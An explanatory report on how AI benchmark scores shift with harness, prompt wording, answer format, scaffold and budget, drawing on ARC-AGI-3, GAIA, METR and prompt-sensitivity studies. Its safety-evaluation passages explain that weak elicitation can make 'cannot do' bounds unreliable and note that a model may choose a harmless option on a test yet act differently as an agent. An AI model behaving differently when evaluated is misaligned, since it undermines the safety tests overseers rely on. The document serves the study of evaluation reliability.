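# Carrying AI capability and risk estimates from one evaluation setting to another

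## What does it mean to carry an estimate from one evaluation setting to another?

An AI evaluation estimates what an AI model can do or how it behaves by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. The tester first has to decide how to word the instructions, which tools to connect, how much text the model may write, and what happens to its earlier work once a conversation grows long. These decisions change the result, sometimes greatly. But the people who use the result mostly care about conditions the tester did not try, such as a commercial product or a determined attacker's computer. Carrying an estimate from one evaluation setting to another means using a result from one set of conditions as evidence about another.

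### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for AI, published two results for it on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with human players. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's "Standard" harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness.

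Both setups used the same games but differed in how much of Astra's reasoning carried over from one move to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

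OpenAI had already worked out why these features matter by testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

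The two headline figures for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from a run at "max" effort and the 99.9% from a run at "high". ARC Prize published the results at every level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
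| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At matched effort, then, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness too. With the Standard harness, the choice of effort level moves Astra's score across a range of 45 points; with the Provider Adapter, the range is about three. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run and does not average across runs, so the small differences in the right-hand column may well be noise. (ARC Prize does not explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.)

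ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as serving different purposes. The Standard harness is for comparing models, because it gives them all the same interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under it, so Astra's 62.7% supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol at these games under these conditions. The 99.9% supports a claim only about how well Astra plays with the context management that OpenAI built for it, a setup closer to how OpenAI runs its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% and declared the benchmark saturated.

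Press reports widely compared 99.9% with 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the error and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had made it. The increase on the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. But a reader who compared 99.9% with 7.8% would have credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

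### Model, setting and tasks

An evaluation setting is everything about a test except the model and the tasks: the prompt, the answer format, the tools, the budget of text or money, the safeguards, the scoring rule and the scaffold, also called a harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold as the software that manages the state of the work, gives the model access to tools and translates its outputs into actions. It calls a model together with a scaffold a "system". Astra in the Standard harness and Astra in the Provider Adapter are therefore two systems that share a model.

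The line between a model and its setting is partly a matter of convention. Hardy and colleagues count the same model at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models. This report counts reasoning effort as part of the setting, because a user can change it without changing the model. Either convention works if the writer states it.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, whether through better prompts, more tools, a better scaffold, more computing power or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). Retaining Sol's reasoning was a form of elicitation. Some forms are more informative than others. After OpenAI published its Sol result, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus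 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

An earlier experiment illustrates his worry. Testers working with Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, a hand-made harness for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness was excellent for one task and useless for another, so even a complete description of the model and the setting would not have predicted the result. A score has three inputs:

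score = f(model, setting, tasks)

The phrase "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" gives the first and the third but not the second, so it does not identify a specific number.

Carrying an estimate over means taking an estimate measured in one setting, the source, and applying it to another, the target. For a company that plans to build a product on Astra, the source might be ARC Prize's Standard harness and the target the company's own software. The tasks usually change too, for example from puzzles to customer requests, but that is a separate difficulty. The main concern here is the change in setting.

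### Rank, score and bound

How well an estimate carries over depends on the claim it is used to support. A rank claim orders models, such as "model A does better than model B." A score claim gives a level of performance, such as "model A would solve 70% of these tasks." A bound claim sets a limit, such as "model A cannot do this."

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 equally hard programming tasks, with a plain prompt and no tools. Model A solves 20 and model B solves 10. A customer then runs both models with a tool that lets them execute their code and read the error messages. Now A solves 69 and B solves 50. The rank claim "A is better than B" carried over from the source setting to the target. The score claims were far off, since a customer who expected 20% from A got more than three times as much. A bound claim, based on the first test, that B could not solve half of such tasks would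 also have been wrong.

In the example, the tool raised both models' success rates by the same amount in log-odds, a scale statisticians often use instead of percentages. For a success rate p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. The scale is symmetrical around 50% and has no ceiling or floor. The tool added 2.2 to each model's log-odds, taking B from −2.2 to 0 and A from −1.4 to 0.8. In percentages, B gained 40 points and A gained 49. A rule of adding 40 points could not work for every model, because one that already solves 80% has no room for them. By the log-odds rule, the same tool would take a model from 50% to 90%.

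Hardy and colleagues model the outcomes of agent tests on this scale. In outline:

log-odds of success = model's ability + scaffold's effect − task's difficulty + interactions

The scaffold's effect lifts or lowers every model by the same amount. It changes all the scores, but it drops out of any comparison between two models that share the scaffold. The interactions do not drop out. One of them measures how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold, and if B had gained 4 from the tool where A gained 2.2, B would have finished ahead. Whether ranks survive a change of setting therefore depends on how large these interactions are compared with the differences between models, and that is an empirical matter. (The formula needs success rates. An ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency against human players, so converting 62.7% into log-odds would be a mistake.)

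A dispute over rankings broke out in July 2026. ARC Prize's leaderboard put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and OpenAI's Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI then announced its own score of 38.3% for Sol, which would reverse the order. That score comes from the public games, while the leaderboard uses a semi-private set, so it is not comparable with the leaderboard scores. The leaderboard's own comparison may also have been flawed, because the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. Two models given nominally the same harness may still be tested under unequal conditions.

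Bound claims, unlike the other two kinds, are easier to refute than to support. A single legitimate success refutes "the model cannot do this", but a failure is evidence only about the setting in which it happened, unless the tester has reason to think that no other setting would have gone better. OpenAI gives an example from one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. On the leaderboard, no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and with compaction.

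In safety work, the upper bound on a model's capability is often the claim that matters most. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies an assumption behind developers' safety plans: if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on proxy tasks for a dangerous activity, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. This holds only if the evaluators' elicitation was good enough. The bound becomes less reliable as the elicitation gap grows, which is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best anyone could have obtained from the same model.

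### Why testers cannot simply test the target setting

Cost is one obstacle to measuring every model in the setting that matters. The twelve results in the table above cover one model, one benchmark, two harnesses and one run each, and by ARC Prize's figures they cost about $358,500 in total. Testing every combination of five prompts, four scaffolds, three sets of tools and six levels of reasoning effort would take 360 such runs, or nearly $11 million at the same average price. ARC-AGI-3 is an expensive benchmark, but a cheaper one would require just as many runs.

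*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce target settings such as classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that testers should not try to after recent failures of containment. A model's performance also varies with the time available and the user's skill, and a tester cannot fix either in advance for the whole public.

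An estimate may also have to apply to settings that did not exist when the model was tested. On the day Astra launched, OpenAI was updating its Codex harness, and the makers of Devin, a coding agent, were fitting the new model into their own. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that the same model completed all the levels in a harness made by Nvidia. Model weights can stay fixed for months while the software around them improves, and outsiders do much of that work without asking the original testers. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations, with a fresh assessment after any material change in a model's performance. This would narrow the gap between the tested setting and the one in use, but some gap would remain because developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can observe it in public use.

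Developers make that decision, and they depend most directly on carried-over estimates. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes sections on elicitation, misuse and testing by outside parties in its assessment of severe risks. Government institutes also depend on these estimates. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models complete on their own has been doubling every few months. An official who uses this trend to judge the threat to a real network is applying results from test environments to a place with different defences and different attackers. Forecasters extend the estimates to models that nobody has trained, and need to know whether rising results reflect better models or better scaffolds.

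Readers of published results usually have the least information, because they can't rerun the test or ask how it was done. After the Astra launch, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who worked on *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked in the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests) for details of an internal benchmark of false statements. According to TNW, they found almost none, and the card did not even give the number of test items.

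## How much does a score depend on the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer?

Testers put each test question into a template, the fixed text around the question that supplies the instructions, labels, spacing and punctuation. They might write "Question:" or "QUESTION -", and label the options with letters or numbers. A person taking the test would hardly notice these differences, but they could greatly change the scores of language models from 2023. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the change came from the models and how much from the way testers marked the answers.

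### Layout and the scoring rule

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested how accuracy changes when a prompt's format varies but its words stay the same. They varied the separator after a label such as "Passage", the label's capitalisation, the spacing between fields and the numbering style. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on which they tried 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

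Changing the prompt's format could also reverse which of two models scored higher, as it did with LLaMA-2-13B and the five times larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

For their main results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. This scoring method was common and took little compute, but researchers began to question it two years later.

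In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They measured sensitivity in two ways. First, they calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the templates. Second, they ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlations between every pair of templates. An average of 1 means the ranking never changed, and 0 means that the ranking under one template did not, on average, predict the ranking under another.

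They then marked the tests in two ways. The conventional way used option probabilities on multiple-choice questions and fixed extraction rules on most of the others. The alternative was a judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, option probabilities put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve scores with so small a standard deviation cannot span 17 points, so the range is probably a misprint.)

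Rankings became steadier too. The correlations below cover the same four open models under both ways of marking:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was 0.96 either way, because the rule-based scorer could match expressions that were mathematically equal. A fixed rule is therefore not a problem in itself if it accepts every form a right answer can take.

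The result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fits less well with the idea that sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means the order still changed a good deal. Individual answers changed too. Human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and found that 86% of ARC-Challenge questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues had switched off random sampling, so on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, changing the wording alone changed whether the answer was right. The average score stayed steady because gains and losses roughly cancelled.

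Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show how much measured accuracy can fall when the scoring rule doesn't fit the prompt. They asked five small open models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge but scored only the first character of each response. A response that began "Let's look at the options" counted as wrong whatever it concluded. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the researchers searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 76%. It reached 81% when they had each model add a single letter after its reasoning.

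Among the four prompts that did not ask for reasoning, ARC-Challenge scores still varied by 5 to 57 points, depending on which of the ten models was tested. But Karmakar and Chatterjee used the first-character scorer there too, so it may have caused part of that variation.

### Measurements on more recent models

The average scores of newer models change little when a competent tester rewrites the prompt template. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and eliminate each wrong option in turn, and a third told it to reply with only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little.

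Scores this close to 100% would change little even if the prompt had a sizeable effect, though. A shift in log-odds that lowers a score from 50% to 38% would lower GPT-5's only from 98.8% to 98.1%. Ku's two smallest models are more informative because they scored around 60%, and their scores changed by no more than 1.5 points. One of them had appeared to gain 17 points from the single-letter prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, but the gain disappeared on the larger set. Some reports of prompt sensitivity may therefore be due only to testing on too few questions.

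Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reduces that kind of noise by averaging eight runs for each prompt. The prompts differed in wording, detail of instructions, position of the question and answer format. The standard deviation between prompts was under one point for Nvidia's own model on all four benchmarks, and at most 1.05 for Qwen3-30B. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B it reached 1.9 points on GPQA. These figures must be converted before they can be compared with those of 2023, which measure the larger spread between the best and worst prompts. If prompt scores follow a bell curve, ten prompts will typically span about three standard deviations. On GPQA, that is just over one point for Nemotron but nearly six for GPT-OSS, not far below the earlier median of 7.5.

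Errors inside the question do more damage than a change of template. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that left the right answer unchanged. For each type of change they recorded the largest drop from the clean prompt, in percentage points, and averaged it over the benchmarks:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B |
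|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Typing errors and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

These figures probably overstate the typical effect, since each comes from a single run of the worst variant in its group. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. Even so, no single number describes how sensitive a model is to its prompt. Stray quotation marks and line breaks lowered Llama's score by nearly seven points and GPT-5's by less than one, while a paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score far more than Llama's.

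Uneven effects like these change rankings. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after a single type of change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. Even a swap of two neighbouring models counts as a difference, so the rank correlation better shows how much the order changed. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and around 0.9 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

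More reasoning makes models only a little less sensitive to wording. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it, dropping 14.7 points under simulated keyboard errors, though on samples of only 100 questions. Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive either. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, the larger Qwen model varied less across prompt formats than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model varied more.

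A model's average score can also stay steady while many of its individual answers change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant statements to logic puzzles changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its total score barely moved. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark in their original wording, but only 25.0% in every paraphrase. Some drop was inevitable because the model had to be right several times instead of once, but the 25.0% is the more relevant figure for a company that needs a correct answer however a customer phrases the question.

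### Multiple choice and free response

Switching a test from multiple choice to free response changes the task, so a model's score can change even when it knows the same answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. In free response it scores 40%. With four options per question, it can also guess on the other 60 and get 15 right on average, for a score of 55%. If it can rule out two wrong options on each of those 60, it gets 30 right on average and scores 70%.

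The order of the options can also matter. Earlier studies found that some models favoured options in particular positions, such as the first, which raises their scores when the right answer is there. Shuffling the options made no meaningful difference for the reasoning models that Ku tested.

The options in a multiple-choice test may themselves give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a common exam benchmark with four options, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may differ in style from the right ones. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23%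 on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The 41% therefore shows how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model taking the test may use less of it.

Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes its answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. They first tested this on hard MATH problems, where software can verify answers exactly. They measured agreement with the verified results using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 or more, even with a small model as the checker. Multiple-choice results scored 0.26, and 85% of the disagreements were on questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

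Scores dropped sharply for stronger models too. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models without the answer options, and the best model in the study scored 60%. Some small commercial models built for chat, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up in the rankings, while several open models with strong multiple-choice results moved down.

These comparisons cover only some of the original questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?") or have several acceptable answers. Human annotators removed such questions, which cut the combined set by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The 20-point drop is therefore an estimate for questions with one definite answer, and it would be risky to subtract 20 points from some other multiple-choice score to predict a free-response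 one. The direction of the error is easier to carry over: a multiple-choice score will usually overstate how often a model can produce the answer unaided. (In safety tests the distance between choosing and doing may be greater still, since a model can pick the harmless option on paper and act differently inside an agent.)

### PromptEval: estimating scores over many prompts

If the template matters, a tester could try 100 templates and report the whole range of scores. But an average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so this would take 25,000 answers for one subject and one model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that collects a small part of those answers and estimates the rest.

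The tester starts with a fixed pool of templates and a set of questions, arranged in a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell holds a 1 if the model answers that question correctly under that template and a 0 otherwise. The tester fills in only a few cells. To spread them evenly, PromptEval repeatedly pairs a template that has the fewest answers so far with one of the least-used questions.

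Next, the tester fits a model from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that exam boards use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. (The same approach can be applied to scaffolds.) In PromptEval each template takes the place of a candidate. The probability of a correct answer to question j under template i is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

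where θᵢ measures how well the template works for this model and βⱼ how hard the question is. The log-odds of success are simply θᵢ − βⱼ. Take a template with θ = 0.5. On an easy question with β = −0.5 the model has a 73% chance of success, and on a hard one with β = 1.5 it has 27%. A worse template with θ = 0 lowers these chances to 62% and 18%.

The fitted model gives the probability of a correct answer for every empty cell. To estimate a template's score, the tester adds the number of correct answers observed to the sum of the predicted probabilities for the other questions, then divides by the total number of questions. Repeating this for all 100 templates gives the estimated distribution of scores.

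Polo and colleagues tested budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers. With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template gets two answers, and a plain average of two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to be useful. PromptEval improves on this by adjusting for how hard those two questions were for the model under other templates. But 200 answers are too few to fit 100 separate template values and 250 question difficulties well. The more elaborate versions therefore describe each template by features, such as whether it contains a colon or a dash, or by a short list of numbers that summarises its text, so that answers under one template also inform the estimates for similar templates.

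To measure the error, Polo and colleagues used complete grids for MMLU and two other benchmarks. They sorted the true and estimated template scores and averaged the gaps between scores of the same rank. PromptEval generally had much smaller errors than plain averages, and the versions that used template features did best. In most cases, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median template's score accurately. The highest and lowest scores needed more answers because they depend on a few unusual templates. For MMLU as a whole, Polo and colleagues estimate that a good estimate over 100 templates takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-prompt runs.

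PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template helps on every question by the same amount in log-odds, so it doesn't account for a template suiting some questions better than others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that this interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability of individual results, averaged over tasks. A prediction for one template on one question will therefore often be wrong. A prediction of a template's average over hundreds of questions is much safer, because these differences tend to cancel, but on a benchmark of 30 questions they may not.

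Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on every MMLU question with every prompt template. Within a subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points. The gap was much smaller when they averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. So the top ranking on the whole benchmark carried over from one template to another, but a model's score on a single subject was much less likely to.

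The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect results. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions on a benchmark of open-ended requests, the order of four similar models changed in 36% of the versions. The judge's task in Hua and colleagues' experiment was easier, because it could compare each response with a correct answer, and its results were nearly the same as those of a second judge from another company.

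### Median, low quantile and best prompt

Once a tester has a distribution of scores, the next step is to decide which part of it answers the question at hand. Suppose two models take the same test under five prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 3 | 75% | 62% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 79% |

Both models average 67% across the five prompts. Model A has the higher median, 70% against 65%, so it is the better choice for someone who will use one ordinary prompt without comparing several. A company whose customers write their own prompts may care more about the lowest score, which is 62% for Model B and 50% for A. B is also better for an engineer who can test all five prompts and keep the best, because its top score is 79% against A's 75%. The top score also matters most to a safety tester who wants to know what a skilled attacker could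 get out of a model.

Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95% quantile (the score that 95% of the prompts do not exceed) to represent the score an expert prompt writer would get, and the 5% quantile for a user with no prompting experience. With only five prompts, these are the highest and lowest scores.

A tester who picks the best of many prompt templates should measure that template's score again on new questions. If 100 templates all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tried on its own 100 questions, the best will score about 62% and the worst about 38% by luck alone.

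All these estimates apply to prompts like those in the pool, and Polo and colleagues leave open how a tester should choose the pool. That choice can matter more than the statistics. The puzzles in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* include statements about what stands in front of or behind what. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them completely lowered accuracy by another 9 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11 for GPT-5. A pool of reorderings alone would have produced a narrow distribution of scores, and scores on differently phrased statements would have fallen outside it.

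Pools of prompts written by a language model may be too easy. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and they point out that it may have standardised the language, making the questions simpler for the models under test. The 5% quantile of scores on such a pool would be a poor guide to how a model copes with people who type in a hurry. The score on the best prompt in a pool is only a minimum for what a determined prompt writer could achieve, because that person can see which prompts worked and write better ones.

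## How much does a score depend on the scaffold, the tools and the budget?

Many newer tests go beyond multiple-choice questions and give a model a task, such as finding a fact on the web, repairing a program or rerunning the analysis in a scientific paper. The model needs a scaffold to do these tasks, and two testers can build very different scaffolds for the same model and tasks. They can also allow the model different tools, amounts of text and computers. Published comparisons range from no detectable difference between scaffolds to a near doubling of the score, and both extremes involve the same model.

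### What a scaffold changes

The simplest common scaffold is a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Suppose the task is to count how many museums in an attached spreadsheet opened before 1950. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a short thought and a command, such as one that opens the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

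A planner-actor-rater design calls the same model in three roles, each with its own instructions. The planner has no tools and writes a short list of steps. The actor follows the steps, using the tools, and proposes an answer. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If it rejects the answer, its reason goes back to the planner, which revises the plan. If the actor overlooked a second sheet in the museum spreadsheet, the rater may catch the mistake. In the ReAct loop, the answer goes unchecked unless the model checks it unprompted. The rater can still be wrong, since it is the same model and has no answer key.

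### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these two designs with a planner–executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out, with no rater at the end. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and design before collecting any data.

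The table gives accuracy on the harder questions. A software defect cut short some runs of Anthropic's three Claude models. The main figures count those runs as wrong answers, and the figures in brackets leave them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
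| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's main result is that Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% with ReAct and 83.7% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These scores leave out runs that ended early because Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. The error ended 314 of the 6,255 runs, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Leaving them out seems fair, since the model was not at fault, but it may inflate the planner scaffolds' scores. The error tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier links from a long conversation, so the missing runs were probably longer than average and on harder questions. The true gap for Opus therefore probably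 lies between 14 and 28 points.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With interrupted runs excluded, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction. If the interrupted runs are included, the gaps on the harder questions become 20, 10 and 14 points, so Opus is no longer the most sensitive of the three, but the gap still doesn't shrink steadily with capability. One explanation Starace offers is a ceiling effect, since Opus gets more than 80% of the easier questions right with any of the three scaffolds, which leaves little room for a good scaffold to raise its score.

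Unequal tools also complicate the comparison. The ReAct runs used an existing implementation with a web browser, while the planner scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any gap involving ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Only the two planner scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between their scores depended heavily on the model. The planner–executor scored 20 points lower than the planner, actor and rater with Haiku, but 11 points higher with Gemini. With Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, the difference was four points or less, within the margin of error.

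Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning on, but left it off because of the cost. Most people who use these models for hard questions would turn it on, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

Averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with nine for the planner, actor and rater and six for the planner–executor, yet it had the lowest average score. A tester therefore can't judge how well a scaffold elicits a model's abilities by counting tool calls.

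### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

AI companies put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested whether these get more out of a model than the scaffolds it had been using. METR reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a plain loop, and GPT-5 with Triframe, METR's own variant of the planner, actor and rater design. Before every action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare them; the scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. For the new test, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

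Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was clearly better than the one it was compared with. METR measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and repeats the calculation for each draw. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, almost an even split. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the draws, which leans against Codex but is not statistically significant. These percentages measure confidence in the direction of a difference, not its size, so they don't rule out a moderate difference either way.

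METR also checked whether the token budget had limited Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code. The model had 8 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Its results had not clearly levelled off by that point, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

Several of METR's caveats concern how well the commercial scaffolds suited the test. METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better there, and its adaptation of both Codex and Claude Code was still rough. Both products are also designed to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. The result applies to agents working alone, and a programmer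 who reads and answers each reply might well see a difference that METR did not.

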